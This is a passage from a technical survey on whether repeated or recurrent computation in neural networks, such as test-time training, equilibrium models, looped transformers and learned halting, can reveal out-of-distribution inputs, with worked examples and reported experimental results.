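where $\theta$ stands for the weights. One forward pass and one backward pass through an existing network are enough. Unlike self-agreement, this estimate doesn't depend on how the network learned to treat its own answer, although the assumption that all weights are equally uncertain is a crude one.

### Training the disagreement away

If disagreement indicates an unfamiliar input, a system could try to remove the disagreement as well as report it. In *IT³*, Durasov, Shocher and colleagues (2025) proposed doing this by adjusting a *ZigZag* network's weights while it is in use, a method called idempotent test-time training. An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further, as with rounding a number. For each new input or small batch, the method usually takes one to three training steps to bring the two answers closer together, then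 restores the original weights before the next batch.

Simply minimising the distance between the answers would be risky. If the first answer is wrong, training can pull the second towards it and reinforce the error. The network could also learn to copy the slot, which makes it idempotent without making it right. Durasov and colleagues therefore keep a frozen copy $F$ of the original network to give the second answer, and minimise

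$$\|F(x, f_\theta(x,0)) - f_\theta(x,0)\|$$

by changing only the first answer. The frozen copy acts as a critic that the training cannot corrupt.

But the critic, the frozen copy of the network, can be wrong too. Suppose the network first predicts a lift-to-drag ratio of 40 for an unusual aerofoil, and the frozen copy returns the average of 50 and whatever answer it receives. It returns 45, so the disagreement is 5. Adaptation moves the first answer to 50, which the frozen copy returns unchanged, so the disagreement falls to zero. If the true ratio is 80, the error has fallen from 40 to 30, but if it is 30, the error has risen from 10 to 20. Adaptation leads to an answer that the frozen copy leaves unchanged, and this improves accuracy only if that answer is closer to the true value than the first one was.

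In the experiments, adaptation usually reduced errors. For high-performance aerofoils, the mean error fell from 38.2 to 37.4, or about 2%, when the network adapted to batches of 16. For cars, it fell from 0.501 to 0.412, or 18%, with batches of four. On rural roads, a measure of overlap between the predicted and true roads rose from 39.5% to 48.7%. The method also beat several other adaptation techniques on photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage. The aerofoil result is the most worrying for anyone who wants to keep using disagreement between the two answers as a warning signal. Before adaptation, the answers differed much more for these aerofoils than for familiar ones. Minimising the disagreement visibly shrank it but left nearly all of the average error.

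Durasov and colleagues support their approach with a correlation of −0.94 between disagreement and accuracy on damaged ImageNet photographs. Each data point is a batch of images, with batches ranging from lightly to severely damaged. Severe damage lowers accuracy and increases disagreement, so we would expect a strong correlation across batches even if disagreement did little to identify which images in a batch the model gets wrong. The result shows that disagreement could help an operator notice that a camera lens has become dirty, but it does not test whether disagreement is reliable enough on single images to decide which ones to refuse.

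An online version of the method keeps its adjusted weights from one batch to the next and replaces the frozen copy with a slowly changing average of recent versions of the network. This greatly improved the results, raising the overlap on rural roads to 69.8% and lowering the mean error for aerofoils to 34.1. However, the researchers presented the road images in order of increasing error, which they could determine only because they knew the correct maps. A real stream of images would not arrive in that order. The changing average also makes detection harder, because a threshold chosen for the original network may no longer suit the adapted one. The network and its critic could both adapt to an input that the original would have flagged, so that it is no longer detected.

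Whether adaptation corrects an error or only hides it depends largely on the kind of shift. The correct label for a foggy photograph or an unusual car is one the network can give, so adaptation may improve the answer. A classifier of cats and dogs has no correct label for an airplane, but adaptation can still make its two answers agree on "cat" or "dog". The answer is still wrong, and the disagreement that could have revealed the error is gone. A system that adapts should therefore record the disagreement before it changes any weights and use that score to decide whether to abstain.

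## Convergence and dependence on the starting state

Two answers may match only because the process is slow and has barely begun, as with the network that closed 1% of the gap in each round. Running the process until it stops changing avoids this problem, and restarting it from a different state tests whether it always ends in the same place. Some networks normally run until they settle on an answer, so researchers have been able to study where they settle and when they fail to.

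### Networks that solve for a fixed point

An ordinary network passes its input through a set number of different layers. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, asked what would happen if every layer were the same and there were no limit to their number. They observed that the features in such networks tend to change less with each layer and approach a fixed point, a state that one more application of the layer leaves unchanged. A deep equilibrium model looks for that state directly. If $x$ is the input and $f$ the repeated layer, the internal state $z$ is the solution of

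$$z = f(z, x),$$

and a final layer turns $z$ into an answer. Because $f$ reads $x$ on every round, the model has what Bansal and colleagues call recall.

*Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) describes the simplest way to find the solution, which is to start from $z_0 = 0$, compute $z_{n+1} = f(z_n, x)$ repeatedly, and stop when the change $\|z_{n+1} - z_n\|$ falls below a tolerance. Bai and colleagues used a faster solver that searches for the $z$ at which $f(z,x) - z$ is zero. It stops when this difference is small enough or when it reaches a maximum number of steps. Training needs only the final state, not the steps that led to it, which reduced memory use by up to 88% in their language experiments.

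The models were meant to save memory, but they also provide three possible signs that an input is out of distribution. The first is the number of steps to convergence, which might rise for an unfamiliar input. The second is the remaining error $\|f(z,x) - z\|$ when the solver stops, which is large if the solver failed to converge. The third is whether the solver reaches different final states from different starting states, which would mean that the input alone has not determined the answer.

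*Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the number of iterations depends on how strongly the layer pulls states together and on how difficult the input is. In the one-number model $z = az + x$, started from zero, the change at step $n$ is $a^{n-1}x$. With a tolerance of 0.01 and $a = 0.5$, the model stops after 8 steps for $x = 1$ and after 15 for $x = 100$. With $a = 0.9$, it needs 45 steps for $x = 1$. The larger input takes longer only because its solution lies farther from zero. If the tolerance were a percentage of the current state, both inputs would take equally long.

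The rule for when to stop looping also affects the model's predictions. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) looped parts of a small language model. They found that the steps its state took from one loop to the next shrank quickly, usually within five to ten loops. The state could then keep turning in small steps of nearly constant length. A rule that stopped at the first small step halted too soon when its threshold was loose, which made the predictions worse. A rule that compared each step with the previous one avoided this.

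The remaining error also depends on how the network was trained and how many steps the solver is allowed. *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (2023) reports that models trained by one method still had relative errors above 0.75 after 8 steps and needed 18 to settle, while a model trained by another method settled within 8. A threshold on either quantity therefore applies only to the trained network, solver and step limit for which it was set.

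### The Asymptotic Alignment score

A computation is path independent if, for a given input, it ends in the same way whatever state it starts from. A rule that replaces a number with the average of that number and 1 is path independent, because it always approaches 1. A rule that adds 1 at each step is not, because its result depends on where it began and how long it ran. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, devised a measure of this property called the Asymptotic Alignment score. For two inputs, the algorithm is:

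1. Start from zero and solve for both inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, which gives the end states $z_1$ and $z_2$.
2. Swap the end states and solve again, starting $x_1$ from $z_2$ and $x_2$ from $z_1$. This gives $z_1'$ and $z_2'$.
3. For each input, compute the cosine similarity of its two end states,

$$\cos(z_i, z_i') = \frac{z_i \cdot z_i'}{\|z_i\|\,\|z_i'\|},$$

and average the results.

A score of 1 means the start made no difference to the direction of the end state. The end states (3, 4) and (4, −3) are at right angles and score 0. The end states (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, although one is twice as long as the other, because length does not affect the score. Anil and colleagues accepted this so that they could compare networks whose features differ in scale. In practice they used larger batches and several starts per input. Leaving out the average over inputs gives each input its own score,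 which a detector needs.

The swap is a demanding test because the network starts from a finished solution to a different problem. The researchers also searched for starting states that would push the end state as far away as possible, to check that the score had not left out worse ones. They did this for two networks on each of two tasks: solving mazes of 13 by 13 cells and computing the running parities of 64-bit strings.

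| Network and task | Score | Accuracy | Score from worst start found | Accuracy from worst start found |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Path independent, mazes | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| Path dependent, mazes | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| Path independent, parities | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |
| Path dependent, parities | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0% |

The search could not find starting states that changed the results of the networks with high scores, but it made the others fail completely. Solving twice from ordinary starting states is therefore a fair substitute for a compute-heavy search, at least on these tasks.

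### Longer strings and larger mazes

Anil and colleagues trained many versions of these networks on 32-bit strings and 9-by-9 mazes, varying the depth, learning rate, solver and method of computing gradients. They then tested them on strings of up to 256 bits and mazes of up to 25 by 25 cells. Networks with higher scores were more accurate if they could run for long enough. Path-dependent networks often got worse when they ran for longer than in training, even on familiar inputs.

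To test whether path independence causes the better results, the researchers retrained twelve of the parity networks with deliberate changes. In one version, half of the training examples started from random noise and half from zero. In another, the number of steps varied at random. Both changes raised the path-independence scores and improved accuracy on familiar and longer strings. A third version penalised the network when different starts led to similar end states, which lowered both the scores and accuracy. These interventions are better evidence than a correlation, but they don't isolate path independence completely, since a network trained to avoid settling consistently may be worse in other ways.

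The most important result for a warning signal is about single inputs. Anil and colleagues used the networks trained with mixed starts to compute a path-independence score for each of 300 strings at five lengths, from 16 to 256 bits. Correct answers mostly had high scores and wrong ones low scores. The researchers suggest that path independence could be used to check a prediction when the right answer is unknown.

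Almost all the low scores came from runs in which the solver diverged, so the state never settled and the remaining error was large. The remaining error alone would have identified these runs without a second solve. The score was more useful when the state entered a limit cycle, repeatedly passing through the same values. These runs had a sizeable remaining error but a high score, and their answers were usually correct.

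Remaining error can be higher on familiar inputs than on unfamiliar ones. One maze network finished with an average error of 11.83 on familiar 9 by 9 mazes and 0.016 on unfamiliar 25 by 25 ones, so an alarm triggered by high remaining error would have flagged the familiar mazes. The network solved more than 99.8% of the mazes at both sizes. Its solver had a limit of 40 steps on the small mazes and 400 on the large ones.

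These experiments all test networks on harder instances of a task they already know. A high score on a larger maze is a reason to accept the answer, even though the maze is out of distribution. Another experiment also made a known task harder, by having networks trained on slightly blurred digits read heavily blurred ones. Networks with higher scores again tended to be more accurate, but every picture still showed a digit. None of these tests gave a network an input from a new class, for which every available answer is wrong.

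### Mazes of a different kind

A maze can also be unfamiliar without being larger. In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested the best maze network from Anil and colleagues and the best one from Bansal and colleagues after changing two features that all the training mazes shared. In training, the starting cell always had a single way out, and the corridors never formed loops.

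When the starting cell could have several exits, accuracy on 9 by 9 mazes fell from 100% to 94% for the equilibrium network of Anil and colleagues, and to 72% for the recurrent network of Bansal and colleagues. Loops in the corridors reduced both networks' accuracy much more. With loops, the recurrent network's outputs no longer changed after 30 iterations, even though many were wrong.

The likely reason is that the recurrent network had learned something close to dead-end filling, a procedure that blocks off dead ends until none are left. Its output agreed with that procedure on 98.8% of 143,000 test mazes. In a maze without loops, the procedure leaves only the route. Loops have no dead ends, so if the maze contains any, the procedure stops with them still in place. A monitor that waited for the state to settle would report success, although the network had applied a method that doesn't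 fit the maze.

Larger maze size alone could also make a network settle on wrong answers. The equilibrium network became less accurate on mazes larger than 59 by 59, and its accuracy was identical after 1,000 and 3,000 iterations. By contrast, the recurrent network solved some ordinary mazes correctly even though its state kept jumping between two points for as long as it ran. A rule that stops the network once its state changes little would never stop it on those mazes, and an alarm based on remaining error would reject a correct answer.

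Adding even a small share of mazes with loops to the training data greatly improved accuracy on such mazes. This helps only with kinds of shift that someone has anticipated.

### Why convergence cannot certify familiarity

Engineers generally want equilibrium models to converge, and mathematics offers a way to guarantee it. A layer $f$ is contractive if it always brings two states closer together, so that for some constant $c < 1$

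$$\|f(z,x) - f(z',x)\| \leq c\,\|z - z'\|$$

for all states $z$ and $z'$. By the Banach fixed-point theorem, repeated application then leads to a single fixed point from any start. Sato (2026), in *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models*, built an image classifier with such a guarantee. It ran up to 4.75 times faster on CIFAR-10 photographs, with a small loss of accuracy.

If the inequality holds for every $x$, the guarantee also covers unfamiliar inputs. Given enough steps, the classifier converges on a picture of a star's surface just as it does on a picture of a dog. The remaining error falls to zero and the Asymptotic Alignment score is 1 for both. The guarantee therefore makes two of the three warnings useless, and only the step count can still vary. Convergence shows that the equation has a solution the solver can find, but it does not show whether the training data contained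 anything like the input.

Networks without the guarantee can fail in the same way, as a model with a single number for its state shows:

$$z = \tanh(2z + x).$$

The function tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The term $2z$ reinforces the current state, much as a recurrent network can reinforce its current interpretation. The input $x$ is evidence for the positive answer if it is positive and for the negative answer if it is negative. Suppose the training inputs lay between −2 and 2. The table gives the stable states for three inputs and the number of steps the state takes to get from $z = 0$ to within 0.001 of its final value.

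| Input $x$ | Stable states | Steps from zero |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.1 | 0.966 and −0.946 | 7 |
| 1 | 0.995 | 3 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 1 |

For $x = 0.1$, the evidence is weak enough that two answers are stable, and the starting state determines which one the model reaches. Any state above about −0.10 moves to 0.966, and any state below it moves to −0.946. Once $x$ exceeds about 0.53, the negative answer is no longer stable, and every starting state leads to the positive one. At $x = 100$, which is fifty times larger than any training input, the evidence is so much stronger than the feedback that the model converges in one step, with no remaining error and no dependence on its starting state.

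All three warnings therefore rank the strangest input as the safest. They flag 0.1 instead, which is familiar but ambiguous, like a stroke halfway between a 1 and a 7. In this model, dependence on the starting state measures aleatoric uncertainty. Like decision time, it would fail to flag an okapi that strongly resembles a horse.

A large network can respond in many more ways, and training might give it fixed points that behave differently for unfamiliar inputs. But the definition of an equilibrium model does not require this, so it has to be shown by experiment for each kind of network and input. The position of the fixed point may be more informative than how the solver reached it. A detector could check whether the end state lies close to those of training examples, as Mukhoti and colleagues did with the features of a feedforward network. The detection would then depend on the comparison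 with stored examples, and the loop would only supply the features.

### A solver that never left its start

*The Equilibrium Is the Initialization* (Singh, 2026) describes an equilibrium model whose solver did nothing, which is a reason to check that a solver has an effect before interpreting its behaviour. The model's update rule came from the physics of systems with friction, and it started from a state chosen by a trained network rather than from zero. One of its tasks was to decide whether a path of at most eight links connects one point to another in a small directed graph. The true distance between the points is known for every graph, so Singh could test whether harder cases took more steps.

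The correlation between step count and distance was 0.009. Because 99.9% of the runs continued to the limit of 300 steps, the step count varied so little that the correlation was almost certain to be near zero. Yet the final state was on average less than a millionth of a unit from the starting state. A monitor that used step count to measure effort would therefore have recorded the maximum on nearly every graph, even though the state had barely changed.

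Singh established this by passing the starting state directly to the last part of the model, skipping the solver. In all 18 training runs on the graph task, accuracy stayed exactly the same. The more common check, which replaces the solver's output with zeros, was misleading. On a second task, which asked whether a statement follows from a set of premises, zeroing the output lowered accuracy by 44 percentage points in some training runs and not at all in others. Zeroing also removes the information that the starting state carried, so a large drop doesn't show that the solver contributed anything.

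Singh first suspected a term in the update rule that pulled the state back towards its start, but removing that term changed nothing. Retraining the model from noisy starts didn't help either; the solver returned the noisy start, and the rest of the model learned to ignore it. In such a model the end state depends entirely on the start, so the Asymptotic Alignment score would be low for every input, familiar or not.

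Singh's explanation is that the last part of the model also received the input directly and could fit the training data without the solver. Training therefore never rewarded the solver for moving the state. In one of the five runs on the premises task, the state did move, but it diverged, ending 171 units from its start. Replacing it with zeros raised accuracy from 81.8% to 83.2%.

These results come from one unusual design and two tasks. On new graphs the model was right only about 62% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, so it had learned little about paths for a solver to use. Singh does not conclude that iteration does nothing in other equilibrium models, and it clearly does something in the maze networks. But the fault did not show in the training curves or the accuracy on the premises task, and Cacioli found something similar in predictive coding networks, whose states barely moved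 during inference. Skipping the solver is a quick test that would expose the problem before anyone set a threshold on the solver's step count.

### When extra loops do harm

A looped transformer applies the same block of transformer layers, the kind used in language models, several times. Users can change the number of loops after training. Harder problems often need more loops, but too many can undo a correct answer.

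Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers*, worked out why this happens in a simplified model that decides which points of a graph are connected. They trained it with three loops on chains of four points, and it correctly recovered chains of 16 points when run with six. With fewer loops it missed some connections, and with more it reported connections that didn't exist.

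The model's state after $t$ loops is a table with an entry for each pair of points, and it follows the formula

$$H_t = E + \gamma^{(3^t-1)/2}\,\big(P^{3^t} - E\big).$$

Here $P$ describes which points are neighbours, and raising it to a higher power spreads that information further along the chain. Each loop triples the power. All entries of the table $E$ are equal, so it treats every pair alike. Training sets $\gamma$, which ends up slightly below 1 if three loops were not quite enough to finish the training graphs. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the part of the state that depends on the graph keeps 99% of its strength after three loops, 69% after six and 4% after eight.

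The formula shows a problem with using convergence as a warning. If the loops continue, the state approaches $E$ for every graph, so the model classifies all points as connected and its converged state no longer depends on the input. This model receives the graph only at the start, and Anil and colleagues point out that such a network can be path independent only if its final state doesn't depend on the input. The exact formula depends on simplifications such as attention without its usual normalisation, but the same rise and fall occurs in less simplified models.

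Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, trained looped transformers to combine a sequence of symbols and report the running result at each position. On one task with 32 symbols, accuracy was 38% after 4 loops, 97% after 16 and 78% after 48. On another, which amounts to adding numbers modulo 60, accuracy fell from 75% after 8 loops to 5% after 48. Models trained with more loops per symbol were generally more stable. The correct answers spread along the sequence at a steady rate, often one position per loop, so longer inputs took more loops to reach a stable answer. The number of loops therefore measures how much computation an input needs, and using it to detect unfamiliar inputs would make a long familiar sequence look more suspicious than a short unfamiliar one.

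Zhang and colleagues also prove that measurements taken after convergence cannot show how a network reached its answer, because at a fixed point one more loop changes nothing, whatever happened before. If repeated processing leaves a sign that an input is unfamiliar, the early steps are a better place to look for it than the end.

### Differences between training runs

Networks trained in the same way can behave very differently on unfamiliar inputs. Zhang and colleagues trained four looped transformers on the parity task, changing only the random seed. All four were perfect at the training length of 32 bits. Two also solved every 64-bit string and at least 96% of 128-bit strings, while the other two solved none at either length. Testing only at the training length would not have shown this difference in accuracy.

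Path independence did not reliably predict accuracy on longer inputs. In three sets of 16 training runs on different tasks, Zhang and colleagues measured the Asymptotic Alignment score on familiar inputs and compared it with accuracy on longer ones. The correlations were 0.31, −0.66 and 0.21, so in one set the networks with higher scores tended to do worse. A measure of how much of the longest training sequences a network finished within its usual number of loops predicted accuracy much better, with correlations of 0.83, 0.90 and 0.58. A good Asymptotic Alignment score on familiar data therefore does not guarantee accuracy on unfamiliar data. These results do not refute Anil and colleagues, who included harder inputs when they computed their scores and compared networks of different designs.

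Varying the number of loops during training makes the results of separate training runs more alike. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on sequences shorter than 20 symbols and tested them on lengths from 20 to 60. In one version the number of loops equalled the length of the input, and in another it varied at random by up to five above or below that length. The table gives the mean accuracy on the longer inputs, with the standard deviation between training runs in brackets. There were 32 runs for addition and 18 for each other task. An answer counts as correct if it was right after any of the loop counts tried.

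| Task | Loops equal to length | Loops varied at random |
|---|---:|---:|
| Adding binary numbers | 22.1% (9.9) | 30.9% (5.9) |
| Nested brackets | 66.6% (33.3) | 88.2% (18.7) |
| Listing each symbol once | 78.5% (17.5) | 73.2% (9.3) |
| Copying | 68.7% (13.2) | 55.9% (8.5) |

Random variation reduced the spread on all four tasks, but by this measure it raised accuracy on only two and lowered it on the others. It also made the choice of loop count matter less. The standard rule sets the number of loops to the input's length. On nested brackets, using the correct answer to pick the best count for each input improved accuracy over this rule by 32.4 percentage points without random variation and by only 2.8 with it. Under the standard rule, random variation raised accuracy on all four tasks, including copying, where it rose from 43.8% to 54.4%. Kuo and colleagues also trained a network to choose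 the count, which beat both versions on three of the tasks and did worse than either on copying.

For binary addition, the researchers measured how often the answer changed from one loop to the next and found that it settled sooner in networks trained with random variation. Anil and colleagues had made nearly the same change to training to promote path independence. In both cases, the training rewards a network for giving the same answer after different amounts of computation, but that answer can still be wrong. On copying, the networks trained with random variation got about 44% of the longer inputs wrong at every loop count tried, so picking a different one of those counts would not have corrected them.

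## Learning when to stop and where to look

A designer usually sets the number of loops or the tolerance at which they end, but a network can also learn its halting rule during training. If such a network ran longer on out-of-distribution inputs, the number of steps could serve as a score for how likely an input is to be out of distribution. Some networks also learn which part of an image to examine at each step, which is closer to what a person does when looking again.

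### Adaptive Computation Time

Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a recurrent network an extra output, called a halting unit, which produces a number between 0 and 1 after every step. The network adds up these numbers and stops once the total reaches 0.99. Its final answer is an average of the answers from all the steps, weighted by the halting numbers, except that the last step's weight is whatever brings the total to 1. If the unit produces 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, the network stops after three steps and weights their answers by 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

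Without a limit, such a network would tend to run for as long as possible. Graves therefore added a price for time to the ordinary training loss $L$:

$$\hat{L} = L + \tau\,(N + R),$$

where $N$ is the number of steps, $R$ is the weight of the last one, and $\tau$ is the price. In the example, $N + R$ is 3.3. Researchers have to choose $\tau$ by hand, and Graves found that the results were quite sensitive to it.

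The method worked well on problems that need several operations. In one task, networks had to compute the parity of up to 64 numbers presented all at once. A network limited to a single step had an error rate of almost 40%, compared with 50% for guessing, while networks with a low enough penalty on extra steps averaged under 5%. In the more successful networks, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the amount of numbers. On addition, the most efficient networks took about one extra step for each extra digit.

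Graves also trained networks to predict the next character in Wikipedia text. The networks took more steps at the spaces between words, and more still at commas and full stops, where a new clause or sentence was about to begin. They took no extra steps on identification numbers, even though the digits are practically random and the predictions had high entropy, as they should. Graves's explanation is that more computation could not have improved those predictions, so training did not encourage it.

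### PonderNet's halting distribution

Banino, Balaguer and Blundell (2021), in *PonderNet*, treated halting as a matter of chance. After step $n$, the network produces a probability $\lambda_n$ of stopping there, given that it has not stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at step $n$ is then

$$p_n = \lambda_n \prod_{j<n} (1-\lambda_j).$$

Suppose the first two conditional probabilities of stopping are 0.2 and 0.5, and the network has to stop at step three. It stops at step one with probability 0.2, at step two with probability $0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.4$, and at step three with the remaining probability of 0.4. The mean is $0.2 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2 + 0.4 \times 3 = 2.2$ steps. In use, PonderNet draws its stopping point at random from these probabilities. It can stop after one step on one run and three on the next for the same input, so a detector would do better to use the mean.

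Training minimises the loss expected under this distribution, plus a penalty:

$$\sum_n p_n L_n + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi).$$

Here $L_n$ is the loss of the answer at step $n$, $\pi$ is the prior, a distribution of stopping times that the researchers choose in advance, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the penalty keeps $p$ close to $\pi$. If the three answers have losses of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.2, the expected loss is $0.2 + 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.48$, and moving probability from step one to step three would lower it. The prior was much easier to set than Graves's time penalty. With a prior that averaged ten steps, networks trained on parity ended up using about three.

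In a harder test, the researchers trained networks on the parity of 1 to 48 numbers and tested them on 49 to 96. PonderNet was almost always right, and its average number of steps rose from about three to about five, while networks with Adaptive Computation Time did no better than chance. A learned halting rule can therefore respond sensibly to a shift it wasn't trained on. *Adaptive recurrent vision performs zero-shot computation scaling to unseen difficulty levels* (2023) extends this result to networks that process images, using Adaptive Computation Time. In both cases the new inputs were harder instances of a task the network had been trained on.

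### Difficulty, ambiguity and unfamiliarity

The PonderNet loss shows fairly precisely what its halting time measures. If the losses $L_n$ for an input are fixed, the distribution that minimises the expression above is

$$p_n \propto \pi_n\, e^{-L_n/\beta}.$$

Adding the same amount to every $L_n$ multiplies all the terms by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are made to sum to one. The stopping time therefore depends only on how much the loss changes from step to step. The table shows three kinds of familiar input, with $\beta = 1$ and a uniform prior over three steps.

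| Input | Loss at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Halting probabilities | Mean steps |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Easy | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Ambiguous | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 2.0 |
| Hard but solvable | 2.0, 1.0, 0.1 | 0.10, 0.26, 0.64 | 2.5 |

The ambiguous input might be a stroke that is equally likely to be a 1 or a 7. The best answer gives each label a probability of one half, which has an average loss of 0.69 however long the network runs. An ideal halting rule would therefore stop as early on it as on the easy input. Graves's networks similarly ran no longer on random digits. Halting time thus measures difficulty in the sense of how much further computation is likely to help. If unfamiliar inputs also raised halting time, it could be used to separate them from ambiguous inputs, which entropy does poorly.

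But the loss is an average over training examples, which don't include unfamiliar inputs. It rewards accurate answers in few steps and has no term for flagging them as unfamiliar. Training therefore doesn't directly control when the halting unit stops on an unfamiliar input. The unit might stop the network as early for an okapi as for a horse, or keep it running on a garbled picture. Both outcomes are compatible with a perfect training loss, and if a picture has no correct label, the losses $L_n$ are undefined.

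Running time can indicate that an input is out of distribution if researchers design the model that way. *Beyond Fixed Horizons* (2025) describes a kind of diffusion model (a system that generates data by gradually removing noise) whose running time isn't fixed. One of its processes turns an input into a typical sample of the training data, and the time this takes is a measure of how far the input lies from that data. The proposed detector simulates the process several times and flags the input if the average time exceeds a threshold. Adaptive Computation Time and PonderNet don't tie the number of steps to that distance.

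Where a network stops can also weaken other warnings. *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks* (2025) studied a recurrent memory that moves its state towards stored patterns. With CIFAR-10 photographs as the familiar images, scenes from another collection had higher energy at the start, but by the fourth step the standard energy score barely separated the two groups. A modified version of the network kept them separate. A halting rule tuned for accuracy could easily stop after the standard score has become a poor way to detect unfamiliar images.

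### Confidence rules and learned gates

In a looped transformer, the halting unit, called an exit gate, affects training as well as when the model stops. Training multiplies the loss at each loop by the gate's exit probability, so a loop with a low probability is trained only weakly to give a correct answer. In *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers*, Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò (2026) set out to separate forming the sequence of internal states from using those states to decide when to stop.

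They trained small looped transformers on arithmetic expressions modulo 23 with up to ten operations. Each network could run for up to six loops. Some had a learned gate, while the others were trained with a fixed weight for each loop, the same for every expression. After training, the researchers made the networks without gates stop once the margin between the two highest-scoring answers passed a threshold. The table gives the average number of loops each version needed to reach a given accuracy. The prior sets the fixed weights for the networks without gates, and for the gated networks it is the distribution towards which training pulls the gate.

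| Prior over loops | Stopping rule | Loops for 95% accuracy | Loops for 98% accuracy |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Equal | Margin | 2.19 | 2.66 |
| Equal | Simple gate | 4.49 | 4.49 |
| Equal | Two-layer gate | 4.30 | not reached |
| Favours early loops | Margin | 1.38 | 1.50 |
| Favours early loops | Simple gate | 2.80 | not reached |
| Favours early loops | Two-layer gate | 3.58 | not reached |

Rules based on entropy or the highest probability did about as well as the margin rule. To find out why the gates did worse, Popescu and colleagues froze trained networks and trained new gates on their states. The new gates worked well on networks trained without a gate, but were no better than the original gates on networks trained with one. The gates could evidently represent a good stopping rule, and the problem was the states that joint training had produced. On a second task, parity, nearly every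 version was about 99% accurate and running times differed less.

The success of the confidence rules is only partly good news for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Under such a rule, the network stops when its ordinary confidence passes a threshold. The stopping time may add some information to the final confidence, since the network can reach the same confidence on two inputs after different numbers of loops. But a network that is 99% confident of "jellyfish" after one loop will stop there, so the stopping time won't reveal an error that ordinary confidence misses at the start.

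Popescu and colleagues also tested the networks without gates on expressions with more than ten operations. The longer the expression, the more loops it took for entropy to fall and the margin to grow. As with PonderNet, the signal for difficulty extended beyond the training range, though the symbols and rules were still the ones the network had learned.

### Ouro's exit gate

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Ouro, a family of language models that is the largest public test of learned halting. The released models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion weights and apply the same stack of layers up to four times, with a gate that decides when to stop. Training first adjusts the gate and the rest of the model together, with a penalty that favours spreading the probability of stopping equally over the four loops. It then freezes everything except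 the gate and trains the gate to predict whether one more loop will lower the loss. The gate therefore learns to stop when another loop would not help, even if the model's output is still wrong.

Popescu and colleagues compared this gate with simple rules on six sets of multiple-choice questions, for both sizes of model. Some of these rules used confidence, and others stopped when the internal state had nearly stopped changing. For each of the twelve cases, they picked the best simple rule on separate validation questions. The chosen rule was more accurate than the gate in five cases, used fewer loops in seven, and did both in three. The differences in accuracy were small, with a largest gain of 0.3 percentage points and a largest loss of 1.8. The gate is therefore a reasonable stopping rule, but there is little sign that it has learned anything about its inputs beyond what confidence and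 convergence already show.

Other work suggests that the gate hardly responds to individual inputs. Mishra, Padres and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Dynamic Computation in Looped LMs*, found that in Ouro models, most tokens (words or pieces of words) exit at the second or third loop, depending on the threshold, and practically none at the first. Most tokens also exited at the same loop as the one before. Mishra and colleagues attribute this to the penalty, which pulls each token's exit distribution towards an equal spread. They instead apply the penalty to the average distribution over many tokens, so four tokens could exit at four different loops, each with certainty, without being penalised. In small models trained from scratch, this made exit times vary much more with the text.

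*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) used a stricter baseline than a fixed number of loops. It compared the gate with random assignment of the same mix of loop counts, so the gate could score higher only by giving more loops to the right questions. The gate beat random assignment once, by 0.88 to 0.861, but that difference is not reliable with 50 test questions. Extra loops clearly mattered, though, since one of the models solved 38% of the questions with one loop and 84% with two.

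The exit loop also doesn't reliably show how long the model ran. *When Does Adaptive Halting Win?* (2026) reports that Ouro's released code runs all four loops for every token and uses the gate only to select which loop's output to read. The gate can also fail during training. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes a collapse in which the gate learns early on to exit after the first loop, so the later loops get no further training. The language-modelling loss, the usual measure of training, doesn't reveal the problem. Exit time in such a model would be the same for every input, so it couldn't be used to detect out-of-distribution ones.

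Learned halting can do better with a different kind of training. *RecurTrace* (2026) trained its halting rule to imitate an oracle, which chooses when to stop based on information that is unavailable in normal use. With the trained rule, the model answered 1,366 of 2,400 questions correctly, compared with 1,313 for the best fixed number of loops at the same average compute. This gain of 2.2 percentage points shows that the weak results from Ouro's gate don't apply to all learned halting. But the network again learned when further processing helps on questions like those in training.

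### The Continuous Thought Machine

Darlow, Regan and colleagues (2025), most of them at Sakana AI, designed the Continuous Thought Machine, a recurrent network that selects where to direct its processing and produces an answer at every step. For images, a conventional feedforward network first turns the picture into stored features, one for each region. The recurrent part then runs for a fixed number of steps, called ticks (50 for ImageNet photographs).

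Each artificial neuron in the recurrent part has its own small network, which computes the neuron's next activity from its recent inputs. The model bases its decisions on how pairs of neurons vary together over time. If $z_i^s$ is the activity of neuron $i$ at tick $s$, the synchronisation of neurons $i$ and $j$ after $t$ ticks is, apart from scaling,

$$S_{ij}^t = \sum_{s \leq t} z_i^s z_j^s.$$

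The model computes its label probabilities from one selection of these values. It uses another selection to compute a query, a list of numbers that it compares with the stored features of every region. It then averages the features, weighted toward the best-matching regions, and feeds the result into the next tick. This operation is called attention. In videos of the model running, attention moves smoothly across the picture and sometimes settles on an informative detail such as a nose.

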